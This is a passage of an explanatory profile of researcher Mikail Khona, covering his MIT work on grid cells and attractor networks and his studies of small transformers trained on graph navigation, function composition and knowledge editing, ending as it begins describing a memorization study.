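# Mikail Khona: from grid cells at MIT to research on transformers

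## Who is Mikail Khona, and what path did his career take?

Mikail Khona is a research scientist at the chip maker NVIDIA, where he helps train large language models. Trained as a physicist, he studied grid cells as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex fire when an animal is at any of many locations that form a hexagonal lattice. Before leaving MIT, he also began studying transformers, the neural network design behind most language models, using artificial problems and models small enough to analyze in detail. He has published on both subjects.

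### Education and posts

Khona dates his interest in the subject to Amitabha Nandi's course on non-linear dynamics and biophysics, which he took in his second year as an undergraduate at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. Non-linear dynamics is the mathematics of systems whose response is not proportional to their input. Such a system can have several stable states, and its starting point determines which one it settles into. Attractor networks, which became one of Khona's main subjects, can hold a memory because their activity settles into a limited set of stable states.

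On his personal web page, Khona says he "meandered around" in biophysics and statistical physics, the physics of very many interacting parts, before he settled on computational neuroscience and deep learning with Ila Fiete at MIT. There he wanted to know how an animal's brain develops circuits that can carry out complex computations at birth, before any experience of the world, and then learn from far fewer examples than artificial networks need. He suspected that simple local rules of the kind physicists study explain much of this development. He also hoped to build similar structure into artificial networks, which he expected would help them learn faster and generalize better. He describes this as his previous work and says he has since moved on to "pure deep learning research".

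His first machine-learning paper with Fiete came out in 2020. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, February 2024) lists him at both MIT and the Physics and Informatics Lab of NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company. The paper gives no job title for him at NTT, so the affiliation could mean an internship or a looser association. The collaboration began by 2023, when a workshop version of the study appeared.

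Khona moved to NVIDIA later in 2024. According to the company's short biography, *Mikail Khona*, he joined its Applied Deep Learning Research group that year after finishing his PhD, and by late November he was using an NVIDIA address on scientific work. The MIT Department of Physics' *MIT Physics Annual* (2025), however, lists him among the doctoral graduates of February 2025. Most likely he finished in the autumn and had to wait for his degree, since universities confer degrees on a few fixed dates a year.

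His NVIDIA biography, which was still online in April 2026, described him as a current employee and gave his focus as pretraining, optimization and model architecture. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage in making a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

### The people he worked with

Khona's coauthors fall into two groups with little overlap. The older one formed around Fiete, who belongs to MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences and directs its K. Lisa Yang Integrative Computational Neuroscience Center. Sarthak Chandra came to her lab from theoretical physics because he "was yearning to use mathematical tools in the real world", he says in MIT's *Sarthak Chandra, Postdoctoral Researcher in the Fiete lab*. He and Khona contributed equally to a theory of how grid cells form modules, which are sets of cells with the same lattice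 spacing and orientation.

Rylan Schaeffer is Khona's most frequent coauthor. ML Anthology's *Khona, Mikail*, a list of his papers at machine-learning venues, has 29 entries, and Schaeffer is first author of 15 of them. The number of distinct papers is smaller, because the list repeats several workshop papers two or three times. By 2023 Schaeffer was in Stanford's computer science department, working with Sanmi Koyejo, and he continued to work with Khona and Fiete at MIT. *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023) lists Schaeffer and Khona as joint first authors in a footnote.

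The second group of collaborators worked on transformers, and the graph-navigation paper of February 2024 shows its makeup. Hidenori Tanaka, of NTT's lab and Harvard's Center for Brain Science, and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, of the Harvard center and the University of Michigan, are listed as equal advisers. Maya Okawa was at NTT, Rahul Ramesh was at NTT and the University of Pennsylvania, and Kento Nishi was at NTT and the Harvard center. Robert Dick of Michigan and Jan Hula, of the Czech institute CIIRC and the University of Ostrava, were also coauthors. Fiete was not a coauthor.

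This NTT and Harvard group describes its field as the "physics of intelligence", which refers to a method more than to any particular law of physics. A physicist who wants to understand magnetism may start with a grid of tiny arrows that can only point up or down, because this model is simple enough to analyze and still shows the effect. Similarly, Khona and the group took an ability that people had observed in large language models, built the simplest artificial problem that seemed to call for it, and trained a small transformer on that problem from scratch. In the 2024 paper the ability was stepwise inference, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Khona and colleagues argued that it might be the main source of language models' apparent intelligence, but that how it works was poorly understood. They presented their results as hypotheses about how large models behave,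 to be checked on those models later.

### The basic ideas

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

Some units take the outputs of others as their inputs. The curve is essential because without it, a stack of units of any depth would compute only a single weighted sum.

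Training is the search for good weights. It begins with random ones. The network processes an example, and a number called the loss, $L$, measures how far its output is from the right answer. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

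Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the network may do its task very well, but its method exists only in the weights. A researcher who wants to know the method has to reverse-engineer the network, much as a neuroscientist does with a brain. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The formula above is the simplest optimizer, and Khona's work at NVIDIA includes better ones.

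A recurrent network handles things that unfold in time. It keeps an internal state $h$ and at every moment computes a new state from the old one and the latest input $x$:

$$h_t = f(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$$

$W$ and $U$ are tables of weights. If the inputs are an animal's speed and direction, a well-trained recurrent network can keep an estimate of the animal's position in $h$ and update it at each step. This is called path integration, and many neuroscientists think grid cells do it. Neurons in the cortex also feed back onto one another, so researchers usually model them with recurrent networks.

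A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. Tokens that play similar roles tend to end up with similar embeddings, so the arrangement of embeddings can show how a model has organized what it has learned. In the transformers used for language, each position draws information from earlier positions through attention, rather than from a running state carried forward step by step. Attention scores how relevant each earlier position is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the positions' contents. The model then gives a probability for every possible next token. To write text, it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

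In the graph-navigation task, the model has to say whether a route leads from one point in a graph to another. The graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by one-way links, and each node is a token. One example begins with the goal, node 2, and the start, node 4. It then lists the route through nodes 3 and 6 to node 2, and ends with a token that means "a path exists". A second model trains on the same kind of problem but sees only the goal, the start and the answer. Comparing the two models isolates the effect of writing out the steps.

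This is a synthetic task, an artificial training problem whose rules the researchers set themselves. Khona and colleagues could therefore check every link in a route that the model produced, whereas judging a chain of reasoning in English takes interpretation. They also controlled the training data. In one set of experiments they joined small graphs into chains and kept 20% of the combinations out of training, so they could be sure that a test combination was new to the model. That is very hard to establish for a commercial language model trained on much of the internet. Their usual model, a transformer with two layers, also takes little enough compute to train many times, changing one thing each time.

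The toy setup relies on assumptions about what it leaves out. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle can be represented exactly as a graph, with each arrangement of the disks as a node and each legal move as a link, but much everyday reasoning can't be. Khona and colleagues also assumed that the model performs every step perfectly, so that any failure must be a failure of planning. They argued that errors in single steps are the least interesting kind of failure. Such errors are still common, and a student who plans a long calculation correctly can get the wrong answer because of an arithmetic mistake.

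### His main papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, the largest of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The first author of a paper usually does most of the work, and the last authors usually supervise it. The table leaves out papers that appeared only at workshops, which are smaller meetings held alongside the conferences.

| Year | Venue | Paper | First author | Question |
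|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | NeurIPS | *Reverse-Engineering Recurrent Neural Network Solutions to a Hierarchical Inference Task for Mice* | Schaeffer | How does a recurrent network solve a decision task designed for mice? |
| 2021 | UAI | *Efficient Online Inference for Nonparametric Mixture Models* | Schaeffer | How can a program sort incoming data into groups without knowing how many there are? |
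| 2021 | Preprint | *From smooth cortical gradients to discrete modules* | **Khona**, equally with Chandra | Why do grid cells form separate modules when the tissue varies smoothly? |
| 2022 | *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* | *Attractor and integrator networks* (review) | **Khona** | Where does the brain use attractor networks, and what for? |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* | Schaeffer | Do networks trained to navigate really explain grid cells? |
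| 2023 | NeurIPS | *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space* | Schaeffer, equally with **Khona** | What training goal makes a network develop several grid modules? |
| 2024 | ICML | *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* | Ramesh | Can a transformer combine operations in ways it has not seen? |
| 2024 | ICML | *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference* | **Khona** | When and why does writing out the steps help? |
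| 2025 | ICLR | *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* | Duan | What do language models retain of the text they trained on? |
| 2025 | ICML | *Representation Shattering in Transformers* | Nishi | What happens to a model's other knowledge when someone edits one fact? |

Khona led or co-led the four papers with names in bold. Three are about neuroscience, and the fourth is the graph-navigation study, the only transformer paper on which he was first author. He was a contributor to the other transformer papers. The last two papers in the table came out after he had joined NVIDIA, but Sunny Duan's grew out of Khona's earlier collaboration with Fiete and Schaeffer, and Nishi's grew out of his earlier collaboration with the NTT and Harvard group.

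## What did he find about grid cells and attractor networks?

Khona's work in neuroscience is about how a group of neurons can hold a quantity such as a direction or a position, and update it as the animal moves. Khona and Fiete (2021) reviewed the theory and evidence for one answer, the attractor network, in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*. Khona's own research addressed two questions that the theory leaves open: why grid cells come in separate modules, and whether artificial networks that learn to navigate can explain why grid cells exist.

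### How a ring of neurons holds a direction

A circle of neurons can represent compass direction, with each neuron standing for one direction. Every neuron excites its near neighbors and inhibits the neurons farther away. If the neurons around east are slightly more active than the rest, they excite one another and quiet the rest of the circle. With less competition, they become even more active. Their activity stops growing when they reach their maximum firing rate or when inhibition catches up with excitation. The result is a bump of activity centered on east, which remains after the input that started it has gone.

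Every neuron has the same pattern of connections to its neighbors, so the bump can rest equally well at east, north or any other direction. The possible bumps form an unbroken ring of stable states, which makes the network a continuous attractor. The ring describes the network's activity and need not match its anatomy. Moving the neurons around in the tissue while keeping all their connections would not change the mathematics.

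This design also protects the memory from noise. Random firing pushes the activity of $N$ neurons in $N$ independent directions. The network corrects all but the pushes along the ring, which change the remembered compass direction. In an attractor with $K$ dimensions, the share of the noise that affects the memory is about $\sqrt{K/N}$, or 1% for a ring of 10,000 neurons. That noise accumulates, so the bump slowly drifts.

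To follow a turning head, the network has to move the bump. The simplest design that Khona and Fiete describe uses two copies of the ring. In one copy the connections are shifted slightly clockwise, which would make a bump on that ring alone travel clockwise. In the other they are shifted the opposite way. While the head is still, the two effects cancel out. A clockwise turn sends extra input to the clockwise copy, and the bump moves until the turn ends. The distance it covers is the turning speed added up over time, which is path integration for an angle. Single neurons can add up their inputs for only about 10 to 100 milliseconds, but this kind of network can do so for 1 to 100 seconds.

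The weak point is that the connections must be the same all the way round. Uneven connections break the ring into separate stable points, and the bump slides to the nearest one. Researchers still don't know how the brain keeps its connections even enough.

### Evidence that the brain has attractors

A circuit that shows a bump of activity in a recording may only be passing on a pattern produced elsewhere. Khona and Fiete look for activity that stays near a small set of states and returns there quickly after a disturbance. An attractor network must show both signs, but a simple one-way filter or an animal's very repetitive behavior could also produce them. For Khona and Fiete, the decisive test is whether the relations between cells persist when the inputs change, especially during sleep, when the outside world has little influence on the cells.

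Head-direction cells, which act as an internal compass, pass all of these tests. In mammals, the activity of a thalamic area with several thousand neurons lies on a single one-dimensional ring. The activity returns to the ring after a disturbance, and the ring is the same in REM sleep as in waking. In fruit flies, the circuit is physically ring-shaped, and researchers who traced its wiring found the two shifted copies that theorists had proposed.

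The evidence for an attractor is weaker for place cells, the neurons in the nearby hippocampus that fire at one or a few locations. Their relations to one another change between environments and don't last through a long sleep, so Khona and Fiete doubt that a simple attractor explains these cells.

Grid cells pass. The theory treats a module as a two-dimensional sheet of neurons with the same kind of local interactions as the ring. If $r(x)$ is the firing rate at point $x$ on the sheet and $W$ gives the strength of the connections at each distance, then

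$$\frac{dr(x)}{dt} = -r(x) + g\big((W * r)(x)\big)$$

where $W * r$ is the total input from the other neurons and $g$ is the neuron's response curve. Suppose the activity starts out almost even, with faint ripples of every width. A ripple with spatial frequency $k$ grows if the Fourier transform $\tilde W(k)$ is greater than 1, and the fastest-growing ripple sets the distance between the bumps. With Gaussian excitation of strength $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, and inhibition of strength $\alpha_I$ and greater width $\sigma_I$, the one-dimensional version is, up to a constant factor,

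$$\tilde W(k) = \alpha_E\sigma_E e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

Without the inhibition, this is largest at $k=0$, so the activity is uniform. Inhibition of the right strength moves the peak to a nonzero frequency, and regularly spaced bumps appear. Alan Turing proposed the same mechanism for patterns in plants and animals.

Shifting the whole array of bumps by one full spacing in either dimension gives the same array, so the possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Recordings from large numbers of grid cells show this torus during both sleep and waking. Khona and Fiete also reject models in which grid cells get their pattern from place cells, because the firing relationships between place cells change from one environment to another while those between grid cells stay the same.

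Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024), in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, argue that a two-dimensional attractor is complex to build and too rigid to allow the distorted grids that experimenters sometimes see. In their model, a simpler, one-dimensional attractor aligns the cells, and the population's activity still forms a torus. If they are right, researchers can't infer the wiring from the torus alone. Khona and Fiete explained distorted grids differently. They proposed that the internal pattern stays regular but its link to the outside world varies, for instance because the animal misjudges its speed. That account already fits one well-studied case, in which grids expand when an animal enters a new environment.

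### Why several modules are better than one

A single module can't identify an animal's position because its pattern repeats, but several modules with different spacings can do so together. For example, on a one-dimensional track, one module might repeat every 3 steps and another every 4. Each module records only the remainder after dividing the position by its period. Position 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 3, so its code is (1, 3). No other position from 0 to 11 has that code, which next occurs at position 19. The two modules can therefore distinguish 12 positions with 3 + 4 = 7 internal states. Adding a third module with period 5 raises the number of states to 12 and the number of positions to 60.

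The code is also easy to update as the animal moves. A step forward adds 1 to every module's remainder, wherever the animal is, so the same velocity signal can drive all the modules. But a small error in one module can cause a larger error in position. If the first module slips by one step, (1, 3) becomes (2, 3), which is the code for position 11, four steps from the correct position. An animal that uses only a small part of the available range can catch many such errors, because most wrong codes correspond to places it could not be.

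According to Khona and Fiete, one fully connected network of $N$ neurons can hold about $N$ states chosen by its designer, while $M$ modules with about $N$ states each can together hold about $N^M$. A single network with a million neurons, roughly the number of cells in a rodent's hippocampus, could therefore hold about a million states. At one state for each 10-centimeter square, it could cover a field only 100 meters on a side.

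The calculation assumes that the modules can move independently, and there is now good evidence that they do. In *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping*, experimenters recorded from several modules at once while moving rats from one familiar environment to another. Each module's pattern shifted by its own amount, and the place cells reorganized at the same time. When training conditions made the modules' shifts more similar, the place cells reorganized only partly.

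However, modules are a little less uniform than textbooks describe. In *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules*, Redman, Acosta-Mendoza and colleagues (2025) found small but reliable differences in spacing and orientation between cells of the same module. These differences keep the cells' combined pattern from repeating exactly, so even one module carries some information about local position.

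### How separate modules could form

The spacing of the grids jumps from module to module, even though the properties of the cells change gradually from the top of the entorhinal cortex to the bottom. Kang and Balasubramanian (2019), in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, showed that the standard theory doesn't explain the jumps. They simulated twelve attractor networks in a row, each with a slightly longer inhibition distance than the one before. The spacing grew in proportion to that distance, which produced twelve spacings and no modules. They got modules by coupling the networks to one another.

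Khona, Chandra and Fiete found another way, which they call peak selection. They first described it in their 2021 preprint and published the full version in *Nature* in February 2025. It needs two kinds of local interaction between neurons. One changes smoothly in width along the cortex, and the other has the same width everywhere.

The interaction with the fixed width gives $\tilde W(k)$ several separate peaks. Suppose they lie at 3, 4 and 5 ripples per unit of length. The interaction with the changing width adds one broad hump, which slides from 5 down to 3 along the cortex. While the hump is above 4.5, the peak at 5 is the highest, so ripples of that frequency grow fastest and set the spacing of the grid. Once the hump passes 4.5, the peak at 4 becomes the highest and the spacing jumps, so a smooth change in the cells produces a sharp boundary between modules.

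In this example, the spacings of neighboring modules differ by factors of 5/4 and 4/3. The full theory also predicts ratios close to those of adjacent whole numbers, whatever the exact shape of the interactions, and the *Nature* paper reports a close match with existing recordings. The match is encouraging but not a very demanding test of the theory, because measured ratios run from about 1.2 to 1.5, and 6/5, 5/4, 4/3 and 3/2 all lie in that range.

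A more telling prediction of Khona's theory is that "there might be no gene or intrinsic cell property that jumps" at the boundary between modules, as he told MIT News in *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*. If genes marked out the modules in advance, some property of the cells should change abruptly there. Finding one that does would count heavily against peak selection, at least as the whole explanation. The theory also predicts that a larger brain should have larger modules, not more of them, so a mouse and a human could build their navigation circuits by the same rule. The researchers applied the same mathematics to ecosystems, where competition between species could turn a gradual change in climate into sharply separate communities.

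### Do trained networks explain grid cells?

Attractor models show how grid cells could work, but their designers choose the connections that produce the grid. Other researchers hoped to find out why the brain has grid cells by training recurrent networks to path integrate and looking at what they learned. In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found square grids in such networks, and a team led by Andrea Banino reported hexagonal ones. These results seemed to show that path integration leads to grid cells.

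The following year, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered an explanation of when this happens. They trained three kinds of network, two of which path integrated, to output the activity of simulated place cells. The networks learned square grids when each place cell had a simple, broad field, and irregular patterns when each field had an excited center and an inhibited surround. Adding the rule that firing rates can't be negative gave regular hexagonal grids.

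Their mathematics explains the hexagons. Center-surround outputs favor ripples of one particular width but of any orientation. The requirement that firing rates not be negative then favors sets of three ripples whose wave vectors add up to zero. Three vectors of equal length add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle, and ripples at those angles make a hexagonal lattice.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete doubted that path integration was producing the grid cells. For their 2022 NeurIPS paper, *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, they trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal in a box 2.2 meters wide. They varied the architecture, the response curve, the optimizer and, above all, how the network had to report its position. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 centimeters, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit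 scored high enough on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry.

According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had a grid-like unit. The 10% depends on which settings the researchers tried. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids in earlier papers, so a more neutral search would probably have found a smaller share.

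What mattered was the output:

- Networks that reported their position as coordinates, or as a distance and an angle, developed no grid cells. Nor did those with simple Gaussian place cells.
- Center-surround outputs could produce grids, but only in a narrow range of settings. The earlier papers described one formula for these outputs, a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, while their code used a differently scaled one. Schaeffer and colleagues got no grids from the formula in the papers. In a dense search of the range where the theory allows grids, one run out of 1,086 beat the formula in the code, and two runs with identical settings but different random starting points did poorly.
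- The width of the simulated place fields fixed the spacing of the grid, so the spacing was the programmer's choice and not a prediction about the brain. Almost every network had only one module.
- When the place cells became more realistic, with several fields of different widths, the networks tracked position just as accurately and the grid cells disappeared.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris of University College London, who was not involved, distinguished prediction from "postdiction". A network with many adjustable settings can reproduce a result its designers already know, so such success is not very surprising. Khona thought deep learning can teach neuroscientists something, provided they first "inject a lot of biological knowledge into the model".

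Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied in November 2022. According to Schaeffer's summary, they defended path integration as the origin of grid cells and offered their unified theory as the explanation. They argued that the results did not show fragility, because grids had appeared where the theory predicts them and not where it doesn't. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller version of the argument in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. With non-negative firing and a mild penalty on large weights, their networks formed hexagonal grids and kept tracking position well beyond the walls of the training box. The trained networks also fitted recordings from real neurons better than hand-designed models did.

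*No Free Lunch* had already questioned this last kind of evidence. Networks with more varied activity gave better fits, but perhaps only because they gave the statistical procedure more to combine. The paper described its evidence for this as preliminary.

After the NeurIPS review, Sorscher's team released more of its code, and Fiete's lab rewrote it for current software, according to FieteLab's *Sorscher 2022 Reproduction*. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) restated their case and judged the unified theory itself to be at best a suggestive account of what trained networks do. In a workshop paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, much the same team concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

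Khona's side has the stronger argument on whether path integration alone is enough to produce hexagonal grids, partly because of its opponents' evidence. Sorscher's team found that networks could path integrate accurately with or without the rule that gives hexagons, so path integration can't be sufficient. The main disagreement is whether center-surround place cells are a reasonable assumption about biology. Sorscher and colleagues consider their constraints simple and plausible, but real place cells vary a good deal, and the grids vanished when the simulated place cells were varied too. The unified theory may still be a good explanation of why hexagons appear under those assumptions.

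A referee of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of theories about the purpose of grid cells, pointed out a circularity in this line of research. Scientists could use a trained network to test what grid cells are for if they knew the biological constraints, or to help identify the constraints if they knew what grid cells are for. With models like Sorscher's, researchers try to do both at once.

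Newer models still vary from run to run. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network that develops both kinds of cell together. Across ten random starts, it developed an average of about 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5) but only 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19). The number of grid cells also depends heavily on the threshold used to define them. In the main run, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the number from 58 to 542.

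### A network that learned several modules

*No Free Lunch* ended with suggestions for what path integration leaves out, including the ability to label a very large number of positions and to correct errors. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and their coauthors built such properties into the training goal. Their network receives only velocities and isn't given correct positions or place cells to imitate. Each training batch contains the same steps in many different orders, so the paths all start and end at the same points but pass through different places.

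The loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{sep}}L_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_{\text{inv}}L_{\text{inv}} + \lambda_{\text{cap}}L_{\text{cap}} + \lambda_{\text{iso}}L_{\text{iso}}$$

The separation term penalizes similar activity at distant positions. The invariance term penalizes activity that differs at the same position depending on the route the network took there. The capacity term favors packing activity patterns closely together, which leaves room to represent more places. The last term, conformal isometry, penalizes the network if steps of equal length change its activity by unequal amounts.

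Several grid modules with different spacings emerged in a single network, which had almost never happened in *No Free Lunch*. The network also kept working outside the area where it had trained. This is a better explanation than one that depends on the shape of simulated place cells, because none of the four terms specifies what a single neuron's activity should look like. Still, the researchers chose those terms with the known strengths of the grid code in mind, so Harris's point about postdiction applies to their model too.

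## What did his experiments on transformers trained on artificial tasks show?

Khona studied transformers much as he had studied artificial grid cells, by training small networks and working out what they had learned. He did at least part of this work as an intern at NTT Research, according to a footnote in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2024).

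### Finding a route through a graph

Khona and colleagues tested whether writing out the steps helps a model judge if a route exists between two nodes. They trained one model on examples with the full route (the stepwise format) and another on examples with only the goal, the start and the answer (the direct format), then tested both on new pairs of nodes.

The graphs had 200 nodes. In one type, each node had a 5% chance of a link to any later node. The other type had ten layers of 20 nodes, with links only from one layer to the next, so its routes were longer. The training data included every link, so the model had every fact it needed. For a fifth of the connected pairs, the data also included the full routes.

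The models answered more accurately on both types of graph when they wrote out the route, and the benefit was larger on layered graphs. To find out why, the researchers limited the length of the training routes and tested the models on longer ones. Writing out the steps helped more when the training routes were shorter.

Their explanation is that the model has to join pieces of routes that it saw separately. Suppose the training data contain a route from A to C and another from C to F. Once a model has written down C, it can continue as if it had been asked about C and F. A model that answers directly has to join the two pieces internally, in a single pass through its layers. Consistent with this explanation, the benefit shrank when the graphs had more links, which make short routes more common. The benefit persisted when the researchers replaced up to 20% of the training tokens with random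 ones.

The stepwise model could fail by using a link that didn't exist, which the researchers call a misstep, or by following real links to the wrong place. It learned to avoid missteps first, and started to get better at reaching the goal only after about 200 training steps.

When several routes led to the goal, the model tended to produce a short one. This is harmless in this task, but Khona and colleagues warned that a similar bias in written reasoning could make a model skip necessary steps. Adding randomness to the model's choices produced more varied routes but also more invalid ones, so the number of different valid routes was highest with moderate randomness.

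### How the model chose its next step

To see how the model found its way, the researchers trained an even simpler transformer, with one attention layer and little else. Its attention was concentrated on the goal and the current node. Attention passes on information about a token as a value vector, a list of numbers computed from the token's embedding. Khona and colleagues found that they could imitate the model by adding the value vectors of the goal and the current node, then choosing the node whose embedding $e_X$ has the largest inner product with the sum:

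$$X_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_X \; (v_{\text{goal}} + v_{\text{current}})\cdot e_X$$

To get an inner product, you multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results.

To illustrate one step with invented vectors, suppose the model is at node A, which links to B and C but not to D. If A's value vector is (3, 0) and the goal's is (0, 1), their sum is (3, 1).

| Node | Does A link to it? | Invented embedding | Inner product with (3, 1) |
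|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | (2, 2) | 3×2 + 1×2 = **8** |
| C | Yes | (2, 0) | 3×2 + 1×0 = 6 |
| D | No | (0, 3) | 3×0 + 1×3 = 3 |

The model moves to B. In this example, the first number shows whether A links to the node, and the second shows how close the node is to the goal. D is the closest, but it gets a low score because A doesn't link to it. Real embeddings don't necessarily separate the two so neatly, and they have to be longer. For a 200-node graph, the model handled new pairs reliably only when each embedding had about 20 numbers or more.

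On 500 pairs of nodes kept out of training, this simple rule was right 99.8% of the time and the trained model 99.6%. The two gave identical routes for more than three quarters of the pairs. The rule also explains why the routes were short, since nodes nearer the goal tended to have a larger inner product with the goal's value vector and so were more likely to be chosen. The model had learned a rough map of the graph only from sequences of nodes, and it used the map to head toward the goal without trying branches and turning back at dead ends.

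### Following examples in the prompt

Language models often do better when the prompt contains worked examples. To imitate this, Khona and colleagues built ten graphs of 100 nodes each and joined several of them into a chain. Each example in the prompt showed a route from one graph into the next, and the model had to find a path through the whole chain.

The model could follow chains of graphs in orders that did not appear in training. But the training chains had at most four graphs between the first and the last, and the model failed on longer chains. Khona and colleagues predicted that large models would also fail on chains of reasoning longer than those in their training data.

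They also tried prompts with conflicting examples, in which two chains led to the same destination through different graphs. The model still reached the goal, but it had a strong bias toward whichever chain came first.

### Combining functions

Ramesh's study tested whether a transformer that has learned several operations can combine them in new ways. Each problem had a string of six symbols from an alphabet of ten and five tokens that named the functions to apply to the string in order. A typical function replaced symbols according to a fixed code, for example turning every 3 into a 7.

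Each of the five positions had four functions of its own, and any position could also hold the identity function, which changes nothing. That makes 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 basic functions. There are $5^5$ = 3,125 combinations if every function stays in its own position, and $21^5$ = 4,084,101 if any function can go in any position.

The table gives the accuracy of 12-layer transformers on the 3,125 combinations. Guessing would score about 10%.

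| Format | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | The 21 basic functions, one at a time | 14% |
| Stepwise | The same, plus 10 combinations | 93% |
| Stepwise | 100 combinations | 100% |
| Direct | 100 combinations | 9% |
| Direct | 2,000 combinations | 66% |

Learning each function separately was not enough for the models to combine them, but a few examples of combinations helped greatly. The models had more trouble when functions were moved out of their usual positions. One model, whose training data included 100 combinations of this kind, scored 74% on sequences of five functions when every function was in its usual position and 48% when none was.

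Ramesh and colleagues attribute the failure of the direct format to the order of the layers. In the stepwise format, the model applies one function, writes down the result and starts again, so it can use the same circuit each time. In the direct format, it has to apply all five functions in one pass. If it computes F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can apply F and then G, but to apply G and then F it needs a second copy of F in a layer after G.

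The direct format did work for pairs in which one function replaced symbols with others and the other function rearranged them. After training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs, the model scored 99% on the full set. The researchers suspect that such pairs are easier because one function depends on what the symbols are and the other on where they are.

The researchers concluded that, of the two main parts of a transformer layer, attention selects the function and the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, carries it out. In a one-layer model, attention picked out the name of the current function and the symbol to change. In the 12-layer model, the researchers measured the accuracy of the answer after each part of each layer. Accuracy jumped after the feed-forward parts and rarely rose after attention.

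Ramesh led the experiments. In the 2023 preprint, the contributions note lists Khona as giving input on the problem setup and the experiments.

### What editing one fact does to the others

Knowledge editing changes a trained model's weights so that it gives a different answer about one chosen fact. Earlier studies had found that these edits often damage a model's other knowledge and its reasoning. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause.

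The researchers placed 2,048 entities on three rings, in a different random order on each. Each fact stated which entity was one to four places clockwise or counterclockwise from another. After training, a two-layer transformer recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. Its internal representations of the entities also formed a ring. They displayed these representations with Isomap, which flattens curved shapes while preserving distances along the surface. They cite Khona and Fiete's review of attractor networks when explaining why rings require such a method.

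To measure the damage from an edit, they recorded the distance between the representations of every pair of entities before the edit ($D_0$) and after it ($D_*$). The distortion is

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_0 \rVert}{\lVert D_0 \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. If no distance changes, $R$ is zero.

The researchers then replaced true facts with false ones, using an editing method called ROME. The damage depended on how far the false answer was from the true one on the ring:

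| Distance from the true answer | Fall in recall (percentage points) | Distortion $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | about 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 places | about 67 | 22 |
| 3 places | about 76 | 26 |
| 4 places | about 75 | 28 |

Recall of facts about the other two rings fell almost as much as recall of those about the edited one. Even correcting a fact the model had wrong lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Nishi and colleagues call this effect representation shattering. The edit forces one entity into a new place, which breaks the arrangement that the other facts depend on.

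The model lost more accuracy when the arrangement was more distorted, but this doesn't prove that the distortion caused the loss. A more distant false answer might require a bigger change to the weights, which could cause both the distortion and the loss. The researchers consider the evidence for a causal link compelling but don't claim to have proved it.

They also tested the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, which represents the months of the year as a ring. Using a related editing method, MEMIT, they made 36 false edits about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. They saw similar damage in Mamba, a language model with a different design, and in preliminary tests on countries and their cities, which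 form a tree instead of a ring. These tests are the most direct evidence in any of the three studies that a result from an artificial task carries over to real language models, although the concepts tested are unusually neatly structured. The paper's contributions note lists Khona among those who gave input on the project's direction and experimental design.

### Text that a model seems to have forgotten

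Khona also worked with Fiete's group on memorization in real language models. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (2025), Duan, Khona and colleagues studied Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two models whose developers had published the training data and many intermediate versions. They chose complex passages that appeared only once in the data, gave the model the first 32 tokens and compared its continuation with the passage's next 64.

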